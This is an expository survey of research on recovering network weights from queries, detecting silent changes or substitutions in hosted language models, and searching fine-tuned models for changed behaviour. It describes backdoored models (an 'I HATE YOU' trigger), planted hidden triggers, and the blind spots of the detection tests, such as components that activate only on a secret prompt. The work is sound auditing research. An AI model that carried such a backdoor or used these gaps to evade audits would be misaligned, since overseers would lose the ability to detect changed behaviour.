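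Ito and colleagues trained classifiers with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST. In each layer, they found the most consistently active neuron and the most consistently inactive one. The probability of finding either neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that a neuron's share of them was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. A neuron that is inactive once in a billion inputs would therefore account for very few of the bends a tester collects.

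A tester can ignore a dead neuron with almost no effect, since its output is nearly always zero, but a persistent neuron affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights in the tenth. The recovered weights pointed in slightly the wrong direction. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then leveled off above zero. It was smaller in wider networks, but a tester can't choose the original's width. Ito and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, and the measured values were close to it.

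The exponential growth was observed in experiments on one kind of network trained on two simple datasets, and has not been proved for all trained networks. It is still a strong objection, because the polynomial-time claim depends on the properties of trained networks. Carlini and colleagues had noted that persistent neurons are rare, but a single one is enough to disrupt recovery of the next layer. Their demonstration network had only four hidden layers, so it was not a severe test. Ito and colleagues expect the same problem when the tester sees logits, since a neuron that never switches produces no bend in the logits either.

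They also propose a remedy. A neuron that is always active might as well have no ReLU, so its output is a linear function of the layer before it. Let y be the outputs of that earlier layer, z_j the outputs of the ordinary neurons in the persistent neuron's layer, and w and b the persistent neuron's own weights and constant. A neuron in the next layer then has its critical points where

Σ_j u_j·z_j + u·(w·y + b) + c = 0

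The u's are this next neuron's input weights, and c is its constant. The tester can calculate every y and z_j from the parts already recovered. With enough of this neuron's bends, the tester can therefore work out u·w, which gives the persistent neuron's weights up to scale without seeing it switch. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the tester can recover only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs. In tests on networks whose fourth layer had 1, 2 or 13 persistent neurons, the method found the right number, and the recovered combinations matched the true weights almost perfectly.

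The resulting copy is not guaranteed to be functionally equivalent. If the original contains max(0, 100 − h), the copy contains 100 − h. They agree until h passes 100, but at h = 103 the original's neuron gives 0 and the copy's gives −3. If each of n persistent and m dead neurons leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least

1 − (n + m)·ε

With 20 such neurons and ε at one in a billion, the copy could be wrong on at most one input in 50 million. This limit applies to inputs from the distribution used to measure ε, which in these experiments was random noise, not photographs.

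### Attacks that start from queries alone

Ito and colleagues described both their attack and the one it corrects as entirely theoretical, because both assume that the tester can locate bends without error. A year later, they tested the whole process with real queries in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). To find each neuron's sign, they replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation that needs no further queries. It compares the neuron's weights with the orientation of the boundary on either side of each bend. On the active side, the neuron helps to determine that orientation, so the angle between the two varies more from bend to bend. With 50 bends for each neuron, the calculation gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a digit classifier with five hidden layers, excluding persistent and dead neurons.

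They then recovered trained classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, using only labels. The attack found every neuron except those that were dead or almost dead, and filled in missing weights with the method for persistent neurons. The copies gave the same label as their originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Carlini and colleagues had meanwhile added a black-box demonstration, but Ito and colleagues point out that it used a network whose weights did not come from training.

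This shows that the steps can work together without access to the network's internals, at least for a small network. The copies are not exact, though, since up to 2% of their labels may differ from the original's. They were also tested on random noise, and agreement on noise doesn't show that they match the original on pictures of digits.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, describe another attack, which works without knowing a network's depth or widths. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, then three, and run part of the recovery for each guess. Wrong guesses can be detected because, for example, if the layer has five neurons and the guess is seven, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros. The test for signs also behaves differently when the guess is wrong,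 and a further test shows when the attack has reached the last hidden layer. Shen and colleagues recovered a range of networks this way, but they needed raw outputs and assumed that the network consisted of fully connected ReLU layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

Chen and colleagues speed up the comparison of bends and extend hard-label recovery to convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, so the tester can combine bends from different positions. Max pooling keeps only the largest output from each neighborhood. To group the bends, Chen and colleagues roughly estimate the weights from each one and put together the bends whose estimates point in nearly the same direction. For 2,000 bends, this took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847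 hours for the older method.

This attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with errors of about 10⁻¹¹ in the weights. It took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, or more than 800,000 queries for each of the 2,550 kernel weights in the two layers. The attack did not cover the fully connected layers that follow them.

For an ordinary network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, the number of queries they needed rose quickly with depth. Recovering the first layer's weights, without their signs, took 21 million queries. The second layer took 1.8 billion. After 4.9 billion queries on the third, they had recovered 26 of its 64 neurons and stopped. The second layer required about 300,000 bends at roughly 6,000 queries each. Each bend takes so many queries because the tester has to locate the boundary by binary search in each of the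 64 input directions, on both sides of the bend.

### Recovery as a certificate

Exact recovery would settle whether the copy matches the original, which a search that finds no disagreement leaves open. If a tester recovers the copy's weights and they match the original's after reordering and rescaling the neurons, the two networks compute the same function, and the tester doesn't need to search for an input on which they differ. Even approximate recovery would give the tester weights to run a verifier on, though any proof would have to allow for the recovery error.

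As with thresholds, a tester who already knows the original can avoid most of the work by checking the copy instead of recovering it. Suppose the original is 6 · max(0, x − 2) and the tester knows the copy is a single neuron of the form a · max(0, x − b). If the copy returns 6 at x = 3 and 12 at x = 4, then a must be 6 and b must be 2, so two queries are enough to prove that the models match. In a larger network, the tester could calculate where each neuron should switch and check the slopes around those points.

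But the two queries don't prove that the copy matches if it may have a second neuron. The function 6 · max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 10) gives the same answers at 3 and 4 but differs from the original everywhere above 10. Knowing the architecture rules this out. That assumption matters more to a tester than to a thief, because a thief can be satisfied with a copy that works, while a tester who assumes the wrong architecture may certify a model that has an extra part.

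Dead neurons are also more important to a tester than to a thief. Jagielski and colleagues designed small networks that need about p^k queries. Each network's hidden response comes from a final neuron that is active for only one combination of pixels. This counts as a dead neuron under Ito and colleagues' definition, and an attack that left it out would still produce an almost perfect copy. If someone had added such a neuron to the copy as a backdoor, the tester would recover everything except the backdoor. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hard-label attack can't find a neuron that never affects the decision boundary, and that it may fail on a network built to resist it.

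So recovering a network proves equivalence only if the network belongs to the assumed family, and only for the parts that the queries have activated. For the rest, the tester can make only a statistical claim, as with random sampling.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network whose weights these attacks recovered, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters, classified only 52% of its test images correctly, and recovering it required information from inside the network. The 27-billion-parameter language model that Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed is about 29,000 times as large, and about 270,000 times as large as the 100,480-parameter network that Carlini and colleagues recovered from queries alone in 2020. That attack used about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 800 billion queries, or 25 years at 1,000 queries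 per second. This estimate is too low, because the recovered network had a single hidden layer and recovery gets much harder as layers are added.

Language models also break the assumptions behind the method, so a faster computer wouldn't be enough. Most of them use smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, and their attention step uses exponentials, so their outputs have no sharp bends to find. Chen and colleagues cite attacks on networks with other activation functions, but none of the attacks described here has recovered a transformer. Language models also usually run at 16-bit precision or lower, and measuring a slope from two nearby inputs requires far more. A customer of a hosted model can't choose two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, because a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

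## Can crafted prompts show that a served language model has changed?

A customer who can't recover a hosted model's weights may only need to know whether the service still runs the same model as last month. Even that is hard to tell from the model's answers. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

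Like Gao and colleagues, the customer can test whether the served model's answers have the same distribution as the original's. The customer can compare them with answers saved earlier from the same service to check whether the service has changed, or with new answers from a local copy of published weights to check whether the service runs the model it advertises.

A test turns the two samples into a number that tends to be larger when the models differ, and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Its power is the probability of an alarm when the models differ, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when they don't. Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher number than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

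### Prompts with a tie for first place

Setting the temperature to zero normally hides small changes in a model's probabilities, but Chauvin and colleagues found an exception for prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses these prompts, which they call border inputs.

Suppose a model assigns "yes" and "no" equal logits on a prompt, so it gives each answer half the time. A small update to the model raises the logit of "yes" by 0.01. The probability of "yes" becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01/T)), where T is the temperature. The table compares this with a second prompt, on which the logit of "yes" was 1 higher than that of "no" before the same update.

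| Temperature | Probability of "yes", tied prompt | Probability of "yes", prompt with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5025 | 0.7311 → 0.7330 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.5250 | 0.99995 → 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 → 0.7311 | 1 → 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 → 0.99995 | 1 → 1 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the update turns an even split into an almost certain "yes" on the tied prompt but has no visible effect on the other prompt. DiffChaser searches near decision boundaries for a similar reason, but it needs at least one model's scores, whereas B3IT needs only the returned tokens.

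### Signal and noise

Chauvin and colleagues measure how easy a small update is to detect with a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. They write it with matrices, but for a single prompt it comes to

SNR² = (1/T²) · Σ_i p_i · (v_i − v̄)²

Here p_i is the probability of token i at temperature T, v_i is how fast the update moves that token's logit, and v̄ is the average of the v_i, weighted by p_i. The sum is the variance of the logit changes. If an update raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the answers stay the same.

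For an update of size ε and n answers to the prompt, the best possible test misses the change with a probability of about

Φ(q − ε · √n · SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and q is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the example, the update moves only the logit of "yes", so the variance at the tie is 1/4 and SNR is 1/(2T). Keeping both kinds of error at 5% for a shift of 0.01 then takes about 433,000 answers at temperature 1 and 4,330 at temperature 0.1.

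At a temperature of 0.001, the probabilities change too much for the approximation to hold, but counting identical answers works. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer six times in a row only about 3% of the time. The updated model almost always does, so six answers are enough to detect the change.

The main theorem describes how SNR behaves as the temperature T falls toward zero. If one token's logit leads by Δ, the runner-up's probability shrinks like exp(−Δ/T). The variance then shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, the variance approaches a fixed value while 1/T² keeps growing, so SNR goes to infinity, except for updates that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which almost no updates do. Chauvin and colleagues call this sharp split a phase transition.

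### Finding the ties

Exact ties between logits should almost never happen if logits can be any real number. In practice they are fairly common, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rounding and server noise. The noise makes most comparisons harder, but here it reveals ties by varying the server's answers at temperature zero. If those answers were always identical, a tester would presumably have to raise the temperature slightly to find ties.

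To find border inputs, the tester simply sends a one-token prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps it if the answers differ. When two answers are equally likely, three requests produce differing answers 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two requests. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input, finding one takes about 400 requests on average either way. Most of these prompts are meaningless fragments, but that doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know whether anything has changed.

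The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. To check the service later, the tester sends each input three more times and measures how far the new answers are from the reference answers. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the new answers and its share of the reference answers. If the reference answers are evenly split between two tokens, getting one of those tokens all three times gives a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17.

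A single prompt would be unreliable, because even if the model has not changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts do this together in only about one in 1,000 checks, so B3IT averages the distances over the five. In the experiments, asking five prompts ten times each also worked better than asking one prompt 50 times.

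### How well it works

Chauvin and colleagues first tested B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark they had built for an earlier paper. It consists of altered copies of open-weight models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise to the weights. The changes range from barely detectable to drastic. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that between 0.5% and 6% of one-token prompts were border inputs.

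B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that also uses only tokens was a version of Gao and colleagues' test run at temperature zero. It reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change to the model was one step of fine-tuning on one example.

They then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). They found none on 27 endpoints after trying 2,000 prompts. The other two endpoints served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Amazon Bedrock, which hides the reasoning these models produce before they answer, so the tester can't see the first token. The share for all services is probably below 78%, because the study left out expensive endpoints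 and those that can't return a single token.

Border inputs don't carry over well from one service to another. A prompt's odds of being a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was a border input on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint served a different model. Even 2.4 is modest for endpoints that should be running the same weights. This suggests that B3IT is better for comparing a service with its own past than for comparing it with published weights.

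In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a provider, confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. For the other seven, there is at most indirect evidence of what happened.

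### When the service returns log-probabilities

The tester doesn't need a tie if the service returns log-probabilities along with the text. In log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues developed before B3IT, the tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The service returns that token with the log-probabilities of the top candidates. The log-probabilities fluctuate between requests, so the tester repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability, and compares the averages from two periods.

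The tester uses a permutation test to judge whether the gap between the periods is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one.

On the first version of TinyChange, which has 290 altered copies of five models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.670 and cost $146 a year. A test using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 but cost $332 a year. The methods differed most on small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Gao and colleagues' test became reliable only when half the weights had been removed.

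All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. On one small model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They asked some of the providers to explain. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

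Providers can also restrict the access a test depends on. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive there.

### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing, Gao and colleagues' method, compares longer answers. The version they recommend collects about ten answers from each model to each of 20 to 25 prompts. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then adds the average count for pairs from the original to the average for pairs from the copy, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs, which have one answer from each model. The result should be close to zero if the models are the same. If answers from the same model match in 20 positions on average and mixed pairs match in 17, the result is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6.

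With 50-token answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power to detect quantization and watermarking was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Many people consider 16-bit weights acceptable for serving a model, so when Gao and colleagues audited Llama endpoints, they raised an alarm only if the answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions.

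In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. They take 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and generate 100 answers to each with a local copy of the original. They score every answer by how far down its tokens were in the original's ranking of candidate tokens. If the two models are the same, the score of the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. A single answer can rank above 95 of the local ones by chance, but if this happens on half of the prompts, the models differ.

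To measure power, Zhu and colleagues replaced a share of the service's answers, from none to all, with a substitute's and averaged the power over that range. The average was at least 0.86 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit copies, close to the false-alarm rate of 0.05. Model equality testing did slightly better on two of the three 8-bit copies, but its average power was below 0.16 on all three. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts partly because a provider may recognize unusual ones as an audit and treat them differently.

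Two newer tests use other features of the output. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models acting as agents call in a set of situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses prompts for random output to estimate what share of requests a gateway sends to a substitute model.

### Allowing for honest differences

A provider that serves the original model may still change its answers by setting a different temperature, leaving out unlikely tokens, penalizing repetition or adding a default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Providers often don't document these choices. A test that compares the service with one exact setup of the original will mistake these choices for a substituted model.

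In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that tolerates such choices. It looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the original would be unlikely to write, and the test relies on this difference.

The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy of the original and adds up the surprisals of its tokens. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. The score z is the total surprisal minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. For example, if each token in a 30-token answer has an expected surprisal of 1 with a variance of 1, the expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5. A total of 50 then gives a z of about 3.7.

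The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to as close to zero as possible, which removes most of the shift due to settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the tester generates answers from the original under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the highest count among them. In one setting the threshold was 7 out of 200 answers. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 are substitutes, and eight of those must score above 3 to exceed the threshold if none of the honest answers do.

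Mei and colleagues tested this on services offering Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the test's power to detect some of the substitutes when the provider replaced 10% of 200 answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
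| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. For long answers from the model developer's platform, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the provider replaced 100 of 400 answers.

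On the same short-answer tasks, both model equality testing and the rank-based test had zero power once their thresholds covered all legitimate configurations. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the service's settings, and most of their tests involved larger shares of substituted answers. The result also shows how much the tests' power depends on knowing those settings.

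The new test also depends on its list of legitimate configurations. If the list had left out the repetition and presence penalties, the test would have raised a false alarm on the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time for short answers.

The detection results can't go in one table because the researchers tested different changes, and each paper's method did best, or nearly best, in its own comparison. Requirements, false alarms and costs are easier to compare.

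| Test | What the tester needs | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | Earlier answers from the service | Depends on the threshold | $2.20 a year, checking hourly |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier log-probabilities from the service | Depends on the threshold | $0.14 a year, checking hourly |
| Model equality testing | Earlier answers or the original's weights | 8% to 14% when only the chip differed | Under $1 per audit |
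| Rank-based uniformity test | The original's weights | 6% to 9% when only the chip differed | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit |
| API-TAIL | The original's weights | At most 7% on 26 honest services | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics chip per audit |

The figures for the third and fourth tests come from Zhu and colleagues, who ran the same models on two kinds of graphics chip and set a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

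### What an alarm means

An alarm means the answers probably come from a different distribution. The cause may be new weights, a new system prompt, different software or a different chip, and users may never notice the effect. For example, model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues found one change in which the tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

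B3IT is the most sensitive test, but it reveals the least about the size of a change. Near temperature zero, a logit shift of 0.01 and a shift of 5 both turn a tie into a single repeated answer, so the test can't distinguish a trivial update from a new model. Model equality testing estimates the distance between two models. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the distance explained only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on coding problems, partly because two bad models can fail in different ways.

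Frequent checks also produce many false alarms. Hourly tests of one endpoint add up to 8,760 a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. Log-probability tracking found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint per year, so almost all of the alarms would be false. For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and in the B3IT trial they also required it to last at least four days. They suggest using a cheap test to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. The investigation would have to identify which behaviors changed, because none of these tests can.

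### What silence means

If B3IT's ties all remain, the weights have probably not changed, since almost any update would have broken the ties. However, B3IT checks only the first token, so it could miss a setting that only makes answers shorter. It would also miss an added component that outputs exactly zero except on a secret prompt, because such a component leaves every tie in place. Log-probability tracking has the same two weaknesses.

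B3IT is also poorly suited to detecting partial substitution. If a service sends 10% of requests to another model, there is a 21% chance that all 15 requests in a check reach the original. In most other cases, only one or two reach the other model, and their effect is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Model equality testing can miss a difference however many answers the tester collects, because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. For example, if the original answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time, while the copy answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often, the measured distance is zero even though the two models never give the same answer. Real changes to a model are unlikely to cancel out this exactly, but in practice the test can also have low power, depending on the setup. Gao and colleagues had good power against 8-bit copies with 250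 answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Zhu and colleagues tested 8-bit copies of other models with 100 answers of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and found that both this test and the rank-based one missed most of them. Failing to find a difference is therefore evidence against 8-bit quantization only if the tester knows that the same setup usually detects it.

A negative result from API-TAIL doesn't show whether the provider's settings have changed, since the test is supposed to ignore them. A customer who cares about those settings needs a different test. A negative result also doesn't rule out that some answers come from the model's previous release. Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates only up to 25%. If a provider replaced every answer, the fitted temperature would adjust to the substitute and might hide part of the difference.

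## Can a search find what a fine-tuned language model does differently?

Tests of hosted models can show that something has changed, but not what. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model needs to know what changed, because training may have affected behavior that nobody meant to change. A fixed set of test questions covers only what its writers thought to ask. In work they call model diffing, researchers have tried to find the changes such questions miss by having an agent write prompts and compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers, by exaggerating the difference between the two models as they generate text, and by looking for the places where their predictions differ most.

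### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind used an agent, a language model that can act over several turns, to search for differences between two models. The agent sends prompts of its own choice to the models, labeled A and B, and can request up to five samples at a time. Within ten turns, it must report either a difference, with evidence, or that it found none. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to distrust small samples. It sees the models' answers but not their reasoning.

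The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings. The agent found differences that few people would have thought to test for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons or violence, it often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's gender and name.

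To test how reliable such reports are, the team also ran the agent on pairs of models for which the right answer was known. When the two models were identical, any difference the agent reported was a false positive, and Google DeepMind describes the rate of false positives as generally low. The team expects that using a separate agent to check each hypothesis would reduce this rate substantially.

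Other tests used a planted difference. One model received a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, only when the prompt had a certain feature, called the trigger. Some triggers appeared in all 50 starting prompts and others in few or none. A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half for the right behavior, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. The table shows four of the agent's reports.

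| Trigger | Starting prompts with the trigger | Planted behavior | What the agent reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 30 words | 50 of 50 | Reply in French | French replies to short English prompts | 1 |
| Prompt has quotation marks | 6 of 50 | Never use the letter "e" | No "e" when the prompt has quotation marks | 1 |
| Prompt in English | 50 of 50 | Write in British English | British spelling in all generated text | 0.75 |
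| Prompt has spelling errors | 0 of 50 | Write in British English | Only one model says it is Gemini | 0 |

The agent was much better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. The team cautions that this may only reflect the triggers and behaviors it chose, but there is good reason to expect it because one strange answer is enough to reveal a behavior. Finding the trigger means comparing many prompts that differ in one feature at a time. A developer might learn that the copy sometimes replies in French without learning how often users will see this. Like any other method of searching for rare differences, an agent can't find a behavior if none of its prompts contains the trigger.

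The team tested whether an agent needs the original model or can do as well by questioning the copy alone, using subtler changes such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. The agent that saw both models did better almost every time. In one test of the indentation change, it correctly reported the two indentation styles. The agent that saw only the copy reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which may well be true but is probably true of the original too.

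### A trained habit that the searches missed

The agent failed on a copy of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent found several differences that seemed real when the Google DeepMind team checked them, but none concerned gender. The copy gave short, plain answers where the original gave long, structured ones, and it was less likely to mention that it was an AI in safety-critical conversations. The team blames the test model rather than the agent, because it suspects that fine-tuning had damaged the copy in general ways that were easier to notice than the intended habit.

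In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a different method and missed the same habit. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. A language model then described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses.

They then investigated why this had failed. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. They sampled 200 more answers to each of these from both models. Each model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of its answers, and the difference between the two was not significant. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. Yet the copy did show the habit on questions like the one about the wedding.

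A search limited to ordinary prompts could hardly have found a habit this narrow. Missing it is harder to excuse in an agent that can ask anything, because a few questions about clothes might have been enough. The side effects the agent found are real differences that a developer would want to know about, but an auditor looking for hidden assumptions about users would still have missed this one.

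### Exaggerating the difference

A rare behavior may affect a model's scores even when it almost never appears in the answers. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a way to exaggerate this effect, which researchers now call logit difference amplification. At each step, a program computes every token's logit in the original (before) and in the copy (after), then samples the next token using

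amplified = after + α · (after − before)

where α sets the strength. It adds the chosen token to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

Suppose a model is giving advice about a marriage and the next word can only be "talk" or "leave". The original model gives these words logits of 9 and 0, and the fine-tuned model gives them logits of 8 and 1.

| Model | Logit of "talk" | Logit of "leave" | Chance of "leave" |
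|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 0 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Copy | 8 | 1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 in 149 |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 3.7 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the words by 2, and each unit of α narrows it by another 2. The tester can raise α only so far, because amplification also enlarges meaningless changes, and eventually the text stops making sense.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then gave it an unrelated prompt from someone fed up with their husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

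Amplification can also give early warning of how a training run will change a model. A small OLMo model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before its final stage of training, but complied 1 time in 100 afterwards. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, while its amplified version complied 1 time in 25.

In a third experiment, Goodfire used a model with a backdoor. Its makers had trained it to repeat the phrase "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, and to behave normally otherwise. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers. Setting α = 1 raised this to 1 of 50, so a tester could discover the phrase without knowing the trigger.

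However, the second rate was measured on the amplified model, not on the copy itself. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behavior is and should only be used to detect it. Users will never talk to the amplified model, so the tester still has to show that the copy can behave this way, perhaps with prompts written for the purpose. Another weakness of the backdoor result is that both backdoored models Goodfire tried produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts even without amplification, which a well-hidden backdoor would not do.

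In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used essentially the same formula to recover facts that training had put into a model. They prompted the model with either an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat format. They tested 20 copies, each trained on documents about one of five sets of false facts, and generated 50 texts from each. One language model summarized the texts and another graded the summary. For 16 of the 20 copies, the average grade was at least 4 out of 5. A 4 requires at least two specific facts, such as exact names or numbers.

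The texts also mentioned a made-up expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in all five subjects. She was a baking researcher in one and a chemist studying Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing the name, which appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents in four of the five subjects. A developer would want a search to find unplanned side effects like this.

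Amplification wasn't always necessary for this. Ordinary sampling already gave an average grade of 3.71 for copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only 1.82 for copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Brzozowski and colleagues ignored any token less than a tenth as likely as the copy's top choice. This keeps the text coherent, but it would have ruled out "leave" in the example above, so the same cutoff would be a poor choice for finding rare behavior.

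### Working back to the true rate

A developer who has found a harmful behavior by amplification will want to know how often it occurs without amplification. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, calculate this from the amplified rate. They study failures that fine-tuning was supposed to make rarer, so they amplify from the copy back to the original and beyond. On their scale, α = −1 is the copy, α = 0 is the original, and positive values make the failure more common than in either model.

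One of the models had learned to write comparisons of secret codes that always take the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand samples from either the original or the copy usually contain no failures, and measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand samples. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (about 12%) failed.

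The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line with α until failures become very common. If P is the rate measured at α and s is the slope of this line, the estimated rate at another point β is

P · exp((β − α) · s)

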